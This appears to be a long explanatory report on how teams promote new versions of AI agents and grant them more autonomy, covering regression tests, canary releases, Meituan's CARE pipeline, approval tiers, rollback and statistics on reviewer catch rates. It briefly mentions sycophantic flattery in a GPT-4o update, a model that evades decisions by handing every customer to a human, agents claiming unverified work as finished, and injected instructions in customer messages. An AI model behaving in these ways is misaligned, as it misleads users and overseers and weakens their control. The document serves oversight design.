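*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at a large Chinese logistics company. The system recommends whether to accept appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Human auditors decide every case, and when an auditor's decision differs from the recommendation, the system counts the recommendation as an error. It groups the errors by cause, such as a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules that conflict. Five or more errors with the same cause trigger a revision, which typically changes one or two rules. The revised rules must then pass a test on historical cases.

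Waiting for several similar errors reduces the number of changes, each of which might break something that worked. During development, one new rule rejected appeals if the parcel's record contained a code for shared liability, even though an auditor might have just entered that code while granting the appeal. Accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent in a later round and returned to 90 percent after a correction, although each round had only 10 to 20 cases. A threshold of five suits frequent errors that do little harm, but a shop that almost refunded $40,000 by mistake should not wait for four more cases.

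The company used the system for 22 days on 3,349 cases, and a person wrote the revised rules. On 1,462 cases set aside beforehand, the final rules agreed with the auditors 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for accepting every appeal. The rules identified only 29 percent of the appeals that auditors had turned down. Rules added in the final week raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the recent cases that prompted them, but by only 0.3 points on the cases set aside. The process seems to have been better at correcting known errors than at preventing new ones.

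Even these figures may be too favourable, because auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding. If they accepted a wrong recommendation, the record would show it as correct, and the next revision would preserve the mistake. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to evaluate a system. They suggest having auditors decide some cases without seeing the recommendation.

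Regression testing still proved useful. When practitioners replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without testing it first, average accuracy across five models was 66.8 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for the old rules. But a regression test can be too strict. An automated version of the process replayed 15 earlier cases and undid a revision if accuracy fell by more than two points, so one additional error was enough to undo it. The check made no clear difference to decisions on appeals and lowered accuracy in classifying them by about five points, so Zha and colleagues turned it off. A larger set of old cases would make it easier to distinguish a harmful revision from one unlucky result.

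### Training data and the promotion record

A rejection with a correction can also become training data, because it pairs a wrong answer with a better one. Developers can train the model on these pairs or add them to its instructions as examples. A rejection without a reason is much less useful. If developers trained an agent to avoid everything that projects had rejected, they would discourage good code that was rejected only because it duplicated someone else's.

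AgentX has a related problem because it adds rejected ideas to an "avoid set" so that the agent does not propose them again in the next round. This makes sense for an idea that breaks a fixed rule. But an idea that failed because its setting was busy might be worth trying a month later, so the entry should expire when the setting becomes free. AgentX is more careful with lessons from its offline model experiments. According to Lao and colleagues, a lesson needs support from at least two independent runs, and another agent then tries to disprove the explanation before the system relies on it. A team could apply the same precautions to lessons from rejections.

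As with automated checks, the cases used for training should not also be used to test whether the training worked. Zha and colleagues found that five models' average decision accuracy rose from 69.2 to 78.9 percent on the 111 cases that had guided the researchers' revisions. On 40 other cases, it was effectively unchanged, going from 76.4 to 75.1 percent. The revisions had some value, since the accuracy of the rules in classifying those 40 cases rose from 36.4 to 52.2 percent. But the large improvement in decisions appeared only on the cases that had guided the revisions.

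Finally, the rejection belongs in the record that managers consult before a promotion. It counts once, under the version that made the proposal and the type of action involved, and it stays in that version's record after the fault is repaired. The team should define in advance which causes count as agent errors, since people who want a promotion to succeed may be tempted to blame the platform.

When some rejections have no recorded reason, the share of proposals rejected because of agent errors should be reported as a range. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 100 refunds and employees reject 12. Five rejections were clearly due to the agent's mistakes, four had other causes, and three have no recorded reason. That share is then between 5 and 8 percent. The agent's full error rate is higher if employees also corrected some amounts before approval or approved refunds they should have refused.

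## Putting a new version into production

A regression test made from a rejected refund protects customers only if every new version must pass it before going live. Published release processes for agents run such tests early and finish with a person's approval and a way to restore the old version.

### The usual sequence

Suppose the shop wants to give its refund agent a rewritten prompt. The team first tests the new version offline, where it cannot move real money, on general cases and on regression cases from past mistakes. If it passes, it handles a small share of real requests while the old version handles the rest, which is called a canary release. A person then approves the full release, and the team keeps the old version in case it has to go back. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* describes a similar pipeline, with a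 security scan before deployment. A survey, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), reports a recommendation for an independent review between the canary and the wider release.

Offline tests need repetition because an agent may respond differently to the same request. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, counts a safety case as passed only if the agent succeeds in every one of three to five runs. An agent that handles a case correctly 90 percent of the time would pass five runs in a row only 59 percent of the time. The method also adds regression cases but never removes them, and reports results separately for each scenario. A team would still have to update a case when its policy changes. For example, a test that forbids refunding delivery charges would be wrong once the shop starts refunding them.

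*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending the canary 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to reveal crashes or a wave of complaints, but a customer who receives too small a refund may not notice for a week. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accepts a traffic split for an agent that only summarises text. For an agent that changes records, it suggests that it may be more appropriate to require approval for the new version's actions or to run it in shadow mode, where its actions have no effect. The new version must not modify itself during the trial, or the team would be watching a different agent from the one that passed the offline tests.

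### Vetoes and scores

A bad result at some steps stops a release, however good the other results are. AWS recommends such vetoes for task completion, invented information and choice of tools, with thresholds that start at the current version's level and tighten over time. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), an automated gate blocked 2 of 38 evaluation runs, both because the application's score for supporting its answers with evidence had fallen to 50 percent, below the minimum of 56.

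Some test results can block a release, while others only add to a score or to somebody's overall impression. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release in which this distinction mattered. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it much more inclined to flatter and agree with users. GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent, but the decision to release the update was an ordinary version promotion. Safety tests for direct harm could block the launch. Tests for invented information and deception mostly tracked progress, and no test in the release process measured flattery.

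The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good.

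The testers noticed something that the measurements had missed, but their doubts were only one consideration among several. A single failure does not show how often such doubts are right, and a team that stopped every release because somebody felt uneasy would lose many good ones. A reasonable compromise is to let an expert's doubt delay the release until someone has tested for the suspected fault.

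### How CARE confirms a failure

The fullest published account of version promotion for a working agent comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a customer-service agent with a smaller model of its own. The agent handles food-delivery complaints in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Between July and October 2026, Meituan deployed six versions of its model to customers, V0 to V5, and trained each one after V0 on the previous version's mistakes.

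An outside model continuously checks customers' conversations for those mistakes, so Meituan's model never evaluates its own work. The outside model ranks conversations by how suspicious they look, then examines some of the most suspicious, some borderline ones, and a sample of rare or apparently normal ones. Without that variety, it would keep finding familiar kinds of fault. It is given the dialogue, the results of the agent's tools and the rules in force, but not which version was answering or how anyone had rated the conversation. A case becomes training data only if an independent review confirms the fault and a final check finds complete evidence and one identifiable faulty turn.

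A low rating or an angry customer is not enough to show that the agent made a mistake. In one conversation, a customer demanded a refund for a cancelled order, and the agent never said whether the refund would be paid. But the system had not returned an order number, and in that situation the agent's instructions allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. The analysis was sent back at the first review, and at the second the agent was found to have behaved correctly.

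In another conversation, a customer complained about an order from one merchant, and the agent looked up an order from a different one. The customer corrected it, but the agent showed the wrong order again. The inspection confirmed the failure, but its cause was less clear because the tool that identifies the order had also returned the wrong one.

### Separating model errors from other faults

If Meituan retrained its model on the second conversation, the model might learn not to rely on a tool that somebody was about to repair. Before any training, CARE therefore attributes each confirmed failure to the model, its instructions, the tools and surrounding software, the inspection itself, or the infrastructure. Only model errors become training data. Inspection errors lead to a correction of the inspector, and the other faults go to repair.

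Where possible, CARE replays the conversation and changes one part at a time. If the model makes the same mistake with correct instructions and working tools, the model is the cause. If a tool failed first and the model made a mistake later, the case goes to the people who maintain the tool, because the model was working from bad information. Cases with no clear cause keep the label "unknown".

For each model error, CARE cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. An outside model then writes a correction that follows the rules in force at the time and relies only on what the agent could have known then. The last update used 280 such corrections.

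Jiang and colleagues do not report how often CARE's attribution is right. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the difficulty. It describes an assistant for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and a program that works out why the assistant's answers fail. Among other things, the program has to distinguish facts missing from the documentation, which somebody has to write, from facts that are there but that the search did not find. After several rounds of improvement, the program agreed with experts on 123 of 150 answers. On 52 answers not used in the improvements, it agreed on 40 and gave the wrong diagnosis for nearly a quarter. If CARE's attribution were equally unreliable, a good deal of its training data would come from faults that the model did not cause.

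### Why training failures and test cases stay apart

As with the logistics company's rules, training may improve a model mainly on the cases in its training data. Meituan therefore trains on failures from real conversations and tests on simulated conversations, which software generates from the current instructions. During a test, the model has no access to the diagnoses or corrections used in training.

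The separation is incomplete in one respect, because the same inspection procedure finds the training failures and grades the simulated conversations. Any kind of fault the inspector cannot recognise will be missing from both the training failures and the grades, so Jiang and colleagues describe the measured rate of bad cases as a lower bound.

### The promotion rule

The test has 559 simulated cases. In each, one program acts as the customer and another as the company's order system. The agent passes if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the order in the right state. A refund counts only if the simulated system has executed it, whatever the agent tells the customer. Simulation accuracy is the share of cases passed. The inspector then reads the same conversations, and the bad-case rate is the share with a confirmed fault. A conversation can pass the simulation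 and still be a bad case, for example if the agent resolves the complaint but blames the customer.

The combined score is the average of the accuracy and 100 minus the bad-case rate:

score = (accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)) / 2

A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. It must then hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve it. The score is the average of two percentages, the accuracy and 100 minus the bad-case rate. V0 had an accuracy of 93.0 percent and a bad-case rate of 6.42 percent, for a score of 93.29. After five rounds of training, V5 had an accuracy of 94.1 percent and a bad-case rate of 1.97 percent, for a score of 96.07.

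| Version | Accuracy (%) | Bad-case rate (%) | Score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The score rose every time, so the rule would have accepted all five updates. But it would have rejected two of the four variants Meituan trained for the last update. Those two scored 94.56 and 95.07, below V4's 95.53, while the other two scored 95.80 and 96.07.

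### What an average can hide

V5's accuracy was 1.07 points lower than V4's, but its bad-case rate was 2.14 points lower, so its score rose by about half a point. In a test of 559 cases, that amounts to six fewer passes and 12 fewer bad cases. Meituan may reasonably prefer this exchange, but the rule would also allow a much less attractive one, in which a successor to V4 has no bad cases but loses up to 4.11 points of accuracy, or about 23 passes. A team that would not accept such a loss needs a separate limit for each measure.

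Combining accuracy with the bad-case rate does prevent a worse mistake, which is promoting a model for its low bad-case rate alone. Another training method produced a model that handed customers to a human in the first turn. Its bad-case rate was 1.88 percent, slightly lower than V5's, because it made hardly any decisions that could be wrong. But its accuracy was only 15.1 percent, so its combined score was 56.61.

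An average also hides changes within a single measure. Six fewer passes could mean that V5 failed six cases that V4 had passed, or that it failed 30 such cases and passed 24 that V4 had failed. Jiang and colleagues define a case-by-case comparison, but it adds gains and losses together, so they cancel out. *AgentDevel* (2026) instead considers cases that change from pass to fail separately from those that change from fail to pass when deciding whether to release a new version.

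A new version can change many individual outcomes while barely moving the average. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested three prompt changes on an agent that handled 50 simulated airline tasks. Across the three, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The average barely moved, although the changes altered the outcome of 17 percent of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*. Automatic grades of LinkedIn's support agent agreed with human judgements 87 percent of the time when they were based on several separate qualities, but only 67 percent of the time when they were a single overall score.

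Small differences in a score may also be noise. One extra pass raises CARE's score by 0.09, and V4 beat V3 by only 0.11. Meituan reports no margins of error for its offline results. At Argonne, an edit that didn't change a prompt's meaning altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. Jiang and colleagues at Argonne therefore predict which cases a change should improve and which it should leave unaffected before they test it, and accept the change only if both predictions hold. They accepted three of the 12 changes they tested this way.

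V5's score is probably also a little too high because Meituan chose it as the best of four variants on the same test that decided its promotion. When several candidates are similar, part of the best one's lead is usually luck. Wang and Qi recommend keeping some test tasks that are not used to choose between candidates.

### The live comparison and the person who approves

In the live comparison, Meituan's model and GPT-5.4 serve different customers at the same time, so seasonal changes and software repairs affect both models equally. Meituan then compares the share of customers who give each model four or five stars. But this compares the candidate with GPT-5.4, not with the version it would replace. V1 scored better than V0 offline, but in the live comparison it trailed GPT-5.4 by 8.02 points, while V0 had trailed by 4.57. Meituan still used V1 as the starting point for V2.

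The wider gap may be due to chance, since few customers left ratings in the early periods. Jiang and colleagues do not state what result would count as passing the live comparison, so it is unclear whether it could have stopped any version. Even V5's lead of 1.73 points could easily be due to chance, since the published p-value of 0.47 implies that V5 could plausibly be anywhere from about three points worse than GPT-5.4 to six points better.

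A person, whom the paper calls an accountable owner, approves each release. The paper gives no criteria for approval and reports no case in which anyone refused a candidate. The approver may have stopped bad versions that Meituan never described, or may have agreed to everything that passed the earlier steps, so it is unclear how much human approval contributed to CARE's results.

A company could check whether its approver is right to refuse versions by recording each refusal with its reason and then testing the refused version further. It could also plant a faulty candidate, as the shop might plant a bad refund. A version that sends every customer to a human would be a fair test of whether the approver reads anything beyond the bad-case rate.

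Argonne also requires the people responsible for its documentation to approve each change that the system proposes. As of November 2026, no such change had reached the live assistant, so Argonne cannot yet supply the missing evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o launch remains more informative because OpenAI published what the decision-makers knew and why they went ahead.

Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows* recommends that production approvals be explicit, auditable and assigned to a named role. It also recommends giving the approver test results and, for high-impact changes, a rollback plan. To decide on the shop's new prompt, Carla would need the overall score, the canary results and the cases that used to pass and now fail. She would also need to know in advance which results require her to reject the prompt.

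### AWS's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes by risk, because requiring a person to approve every change would slow routine work and encourage people to bypass the process.

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated validation only |
| 2, medium risk | New tool integration, restructured prompt, model settings | Automated validation and peer review |
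| 3, high risk | New model, new category of tool, changed safety limits, more autonomy | Automated validation and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

Automated validation runs first in every tier, so nobody spends time reviewing a version that has already failed. If an approver is unavailable, AWS suggests passing higher-risk changes to a substitute and approving low-risk ones automatically. Automatic approval is defensible if the change has passed validation and the old version is ready to be restored.

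It is hard to decide which edits are low risk. AWS reserves the first tier for edits that cannot materially change behaviour, but even a short prompt edit can do so. Adding "refund promptly" to the shop's prompt might lead the agent to skip the delivery record, even though it looks like only a wording change. It would be safer to assign the tier after the offline tests, when the team knows how many outcomes the edit has changed.

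Wang and Qi of Uniphore, a company whose platform hosts other businesses' agents, let a change go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its automated judge agrees with a trusted standard. Edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live this way, but a person must approve any retraining of the model.

The second condition came from a failure in one of the platform's automated judges. The judge was supposed to mark down unbalanced training data, but it returned the same score in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. Nobody had noticed, because it always produced a number. Wang and Qi suggest removing the information that a judge should react to and checking that its score changes.

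AWS's tiers depend mainly on how much harm a change could do, while Uniphore's rule depends mainly on whether the platform can detect and undo a bad change. Uniphore's rule could let a new refund prompt go live without anyone reading it, even if the prompt controlled large payments. A low-risk change under AWS's tiers could rely on an automated check that nobody had tested. A team could combine the two approaches by letting a change skip human approval only if it is low in risk, easy to reverse and covered by a check that has itself been tested and whose quality is known.

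### Going back to the old version

Rollback works reliably only if the team has saved the old version. When Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, the agent behaved as it had before, apart from normal variation. They then asked a model to write changes that would undo the new prompt, without showing it the old one. Three attempts reproduced the original outcome on 75, 83 and 90 percent of tasks, compared with 98 percent when they ran the original agent again.

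Restoring the old version can also take longer than expected. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw the GPT-4o update fully, although it had reduced the problem the night before by changing the system prompt. AWS aims to do this within minutes, using alarms that restore the old version automatically when a quality measure crosses its limit. Its guidance on approvals recommends testing the procedure every quarter. But an alarm reacts only to what it measures. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and people recognised the problem over two days of reading feedback and early results.

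Restoring the old prompt does not recover money wrongly refunded under the new one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore calls for separate procedures to compensate for actions outside the system. The shop can do this only if it has recorded which version handled each refund. With that record, it can list every refund the withdrawn version handled, correct the wrong ones, and contact the customers who received too little.

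## Letting an agent work with less review

After a tested version of the shop's refund agent goes live, an employee still approves every refund. Dropping that step for some refunds would be an autonomy promotion. The case for this is that people cannot carefully review every action. If they stop reviewing the kinds of action an agent has reliably got right, they can spend longer on large payments, deletions and unfamiliar cases. They can also still interrupt the agent. Anthropic has found that experienced users do this more often, even though they approve more of its agents' actions automatically.

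This argument supports autonomy that an agent has earned, so the shop needs evidence that the agent is reliable at the specific task it will do alone. Jarmak points out that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords and keys, where a mistake may lock out the people who would have to fix it. The shop should promote one kind of action at a time, such as refunds under $50 for lost parcels, and judge the agent only on its record with that kind of action.

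### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent's autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives advice while the agent takes the lead. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off. The shop's employees are approvers now. The promotion would make them observers for refunds under $50 and keep them as approvers for the rest.

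Feng and colleagues treat the user's role as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. A designer may require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a limited one run alone if all it can do is arithmetic. A better model alone is therefore not a reason to review less.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a precise rule for promotion. An agent begins each skill by only observing. With a person's permission, it moves to a sandbox where a person reviews every output. It can then progress to drafting work that takes effect after approval, and finally to working alone under monitoring. Both of these later promotions depend on the correction rate, measured over a window of consecutive outputs:

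correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / outputs in the window

The table applies the rule to windows of 50 refunds. Weber and Taneja compare each window with the one three windows earlier but do not specify the other thresholds, so the shop's values for those are invented.

| Condition | The shop's refunds |
|---|---|
| The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier | It fell from 12 percent (6 of 50) to 4 percent (2 of 50) |
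| The current rate does not exceed a set maximum | The maximum is 5 percent |
| If the team has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs reach a minimum score | 47 of 50 reach it, and the shop requires 45 |
| A person has authorised the promotion, on record | The manager signs |

The agent must meet all the conditions that apply, and it can never promote itself. Under the first condition, an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An agent can also easily qualify by luck if the windows are small. One whose correction rate stays at 8 percent would meet the first two conditions in nearly one check out of five, so a manager who checks after every window will probably see it qualify before long.

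Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped looking. They recommend monitoring reviewers and testing them with planted faults. Their pilot does not show how well this works, because it did not test the promotion rule on people. One model wrote answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another model scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods, but nobody's corrections led to a promotion.

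*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar scheme already running in a large cloud network, where agents that repair faults have five levels of autonomy for each category of incident. Promotion requires good results over a minimum period on five measures, including how often people override the agent and how often the system undoes a repair. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90 percent of well-understood incidents alone, and that fewer than 5 percent of repairs were unnecessary and none of those affected customers. This is good evidence that graduated autonomy can work in a system that can reverse every action. But Malik gives neither the promotion thresholds nor the number of incidents, so another company could not copy the rule or judge how much evidence supported each promotion.

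### Jarmak's procedure

The best-known threshold comes from a DevOps.com article, *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*. It suggests that an agent is ready for more autonomy when people approve about 95 percent of its proposals without changes. Jarmak notes that no measurement supports this number. The threshold also doesn't account for how many proposals the team has seen. If people approve 19 of 20 proposals unchanged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to almost 100 percent. If they approve 950 of 1,000, the plausible range is 93 to 96 percent. A team that promotes an agent at 95 percent still has to find out what was wrong with the other 5 percent.

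In Jarmak's own procedure, the team first chooses one kind of action and defines a correct outcome for it. For a restart, the command must finish without an error and the service must be healthy afterwards. The team then states the smallest increase in failures that would make the promotion a mistake, and works out how many observations it needs to detect it. It records every proposal, including rejections and timeouts, together with any later reversal or incident. If unmodified approvals and reversals are both rising, the team should not promote the agent, because the reviewers are probably missing more errors.

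Suppose the shop could accept an agent that gets 0.5 percent of small refunds wrong, but not one that gets 2 percent wrong. It checks 390 refunds carefully enough to find every fault, and promotes the agent if there are three or fewer. An agent with a 2 percent fault rate would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time, and one with a 0.5 percent rate would pass about 87 percent of the time. Requiring 149 refunds with no faults sounds stricter, but it would stop the worse agent about as often and reject the better one more than half the time.

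Some actions are too rare for any such test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the same statistics to safety tests of models, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A shop that pays 20 refunds a year above $1,000 would need about 150 years to collect 3,000 trials. Jarmak concludes that the team's own record cannot justify autonomy for an action this rare, even if every outcome so far has been good.

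### What 300 clean approvals show

The calculations so far assume that somebody notices every fault. Suppose employees have approved 300 refunds under $50 without rejecting or correcting any. The less likely they were to catch a fault, the weaker the evidence that the agent is reliable.

Let p be the agent's fault rate, d the reviewers' catch rate and n the number of refunds. The chance that a refund is faulty and the reviewer catches it is p × d. The chance of catching nothing in n refunds is therefore (1 − pd)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the fault rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

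(1 − pd)^n = 0.05, so p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

For 300 refunds, the top of the fraction is 0.00994. A perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 1, so the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1 percent. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 percent of the planted commands. With reviewers like that, the bound is 0.00994 / 0.136, or about 7.3 percent. At that fault rate, 300 refunds would contain about 22 bad ones. The reviewers would catch three on average, but 5 percent of the time they would catch none and the record would look perfect.

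| Catch rate | Upper bound after 300 clean approvals | Clean approvals needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 498 |
| 39% | 2.5% | 767 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | 2,202 |

The bound is the highest fault rate reasonably consistent with the record. The true rate may be much lower, and the agent may have made no mistakes at all. But a manager who treats 300 clean approvals as proof of a fault rate below 1 percent is assuming that reviewers catch every fault, and no group in the experiments on catch rates came close to that.

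The formula also assumes that each refund is equally likely to be faulty, independently of the others, and that reviewers catch every kind of fault equally often. These assumptions rarely hold. If 300 refunds all follow one postal strike, the shop can learn little from them about ordinary weeks. If employees always notice a wrong amount but never check whether the parcel arrived, they catch no false claims of loss, and no number of approvals can put an upper limit on how often that fault occurs.

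The team must also fix the number of refunds in advance. Some teams instead restart the count after each rejection and promote the agent once it gets 300 approvals in a row. Even with perfect reviewers, an agent with a 1 percent fault rate would reach that target after about 1,940 refunds on average, by which time it would have made more than a dozen mistakes.

The shop can estimate the missing catch rate by planting faults, also called seeded cases. If employees catch 12 of 20 planted refunds, as in the earlier example, the bound is 1.7 percent. Such a small test leaves lower catch rates plausible, and at the lowest of these the bound is 2.5 percent. The 13.6 percent figure comes from testers reading shell commands, so the shop should treat it as a warning and measure its own employees' catch rate.

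Later incidents can reveal faults that reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 13.6 percent of faults, and half of the rest come to light within two months through complaints or bank records. The shop would then discover about 57 percent of all faults. If two months pass and no faults have been found, the bound falls from 7.3 to about 1.7 percent. But it is hard to know that half of the missed faults would surface, because a customer who receives too little will probably complain, while one who receives $40 for a parcel that did arrive has good reason not to report it.

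A careful audit avoids some of this guesswork. Suppose the shop picks 100 of the 300 approved refunds at random, checks each against the delivery and payment records, and finds nothing wrong. If the audit would have found any fault, the upper bound is about 3 percent. That is much lower than the 7.3 percent from 300 hurried approvals, even though the audit covers only a third as many refunds.

For code, an automated test can supply similar evidence. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes that an agent may return code without step-by-step approval only if an independent check supports each claim that work is finished, or the agent flags the claim as unverified. The paper estimates that in 45 real coding sessions, 23.4 percent of the exchanges in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. The sessions came from one developer, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The paper's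 prototype detects only that a check ran, so it would count a failed test as evidence, which a promotion rule could not allow.

Even a perfect record of reviewed work may not predict what happens without review. Once customers discover that a shop pays small claims automatically, for example, more of them may make false ones. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an agent with ten clean approvals could still have a failure rate of up to 25.9 percent, and cautions that even this limit may not hold without review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore judges evidence against the authority the agent would have after the promotion. Its example is an agent that trades with simulated money. Success there may show that the agent respects its limits, but it reveals little about how its trades would move a real market.

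### The approval floor

Some actions should need a person's approval however good the agent's record is. These make up the approval floor, which Jarmak reserves for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. In her setup, an agent may restart services without asking but needs confirmation every time it deletes a branch, deletes a whole folder, or overwrites shared history.

The DevOps.com article requires human approval for any action that could lose data or that affects a live database, security settings or a large share of a system's capacity. It also requires approval for every action during a major incident, when a mistake would do more damage than usual. That last rule is debatable, because waiting for a person also does the most harm during an incident. The article itself says an agent may have to act alone if a program will crash within 90 seconds. A team can allow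 for this by choosing in advance a few reversible emergency actions that the agent may take alone, and requiring approval for everything else.

Even with the floor, a person who confirms every deletion may confirm the wrong one, so Jarmak also limits what the agent's account can do. If an employee mistakenly approves deleting one customer's record, the agent should not have the access to delete the whole table.

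### Whether a record survives a change to the agent

A record is evidence only about the agent that produced it. Jarmak argues that a new model, prompt or surrounding program reopens the question the record was meant to settle. The record also depends on who did the reviewing, so a change of reviewers can weaken it as evidence. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment changed, although renewal could be quick after a minor change.

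Wang and Qi's tests on an airline agent, described in the previous section, give a reason to discard the agent's record after every prompt edit, because edits changed the outcome of many tasks while the average barely moved. But a team that did this might never promote anything. If the shop corrects its prompt every month and takes three months to collect 390 refunds, it will never reach 390 before the record restarts.

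*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) suggests that the person who grants an agent a permission should list beforehand which kinds of change are acceptable. A monitor outside the agent's control then suspends the permission as soon as any other kind occurs. The paper warns against watching only the agent's list of tools, because a tool can keep its name while the service behind it changes, and an agent can save text from a web page in its memory and later treat it as an instruction. The risk can also change while the agent stays the same, as when a coding agent finishes testing and starts publishing.

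The shop's list might allow corrections to the wording of the agent's messages, but not a new model, a new payment tool or a change to the refund rules. After a change that isn't on the list, employees would again approve every small refund until the new version had passed its regression tests and the shop had audited a fresh sample. The old record would still help the shop choose what to test. It is not yet known how much of that record still applies, because Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often changes make a permission unsafe or how often their method would suspend one needlessly.

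### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang's second objection to earned autonomy is that a good record is evidence of an agent's competence but not of its resistance to attack. The shop's agent might handle 1,000 honest claims correctly and then follow a malicious instruction hidden in the next customer's message. The agent may also have produced part of the record itself, for instance by running the tests that count in its favour. If the record alone can keep raising the agent's authority, nothing limits what an attacker could eventually gain.

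Zhang and Zhang set a ceiling on the agent's authority when a user first grants a permission. Below that ceiling, the system may reduce the agent's authority at any time and may increase it when the evidence meets set conditions. If the system proposes more authority than the ceiling allows, a monitor cuts it back. Only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that, however the agent changes, it cannot cause any effect beyond the ceilings that users have set. The proof depends on the monitor checking every protected action and never underestimating an action's effects, which is a hard condition to meet for an agent with many tools.

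The shop could raise its agent's refund limit from $20 to $50 as evidence accumulates, but no higher. It would also need to limit the total refunded, because 10,000 wrongful refunds of $50 cost as much as one of $500,000. Zhang and Zhang's design can cap the number of actions under each permission.

Zhang and Zhang concede that setting the ceiling is a matter of judgement. A high ceiling offers little protection, but a low one interrupts useful work. Managers may also issue a new, higher grant whenever the record looks good, in which case the ceiling only slows the increase. Zhang and Zhang would base any stronger security claim on something the agent cannot produce by itself, such as an independent audit. That requirement is justified for payments, access rights and anything else an attacker would want. An agent that only sorts support tickets hardly needs it, because an attacker would gain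 very little even from full control over the sorting.

### Taking autonomy away again

The Digital Apprentice requires a person to authorise every promotion, but it demotes a skill automatically when the correction rate passes a set limit or when the agent's inputs become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain its level, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

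One reason for the difference is that a needless demotion makes people review some good work, while a late one lets through more faults every day. Another is that a high correction rate is more reliable evidence than a low one. A high rate means that reviewers looked and found things to change, but a low rate may only mean that they have stopped looking, so someone has to investigate before relying on it.

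*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, makes promotion harder than demotion. An agent must complete at least three, five or eight work cycles before a promotion, depending on its level, but a single critical error demotes it at once. Any team member can also demote it without formal approval. In Malik's network, too many failures in one category of incident lower the agent's autonomy for that category, and a rise in failures overall can return the whole system to giving advice only. Khan and K S would also demote an agent if a model upgrade led it to return more unverified work.

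Automatic demotion can fail after the final promotion, because employees who no longer review small refunds also stop correcting them. The correction rate may then fall to zero even if the agent is getting worse. The shop therefore has to keep auditing a random sample of the refunds that the agent pays without review, and count the errors it finds as corrections. Complaints and reversed payments can also trigger a demotion, but they arrive later and don't reveal errors in the customer's favor.

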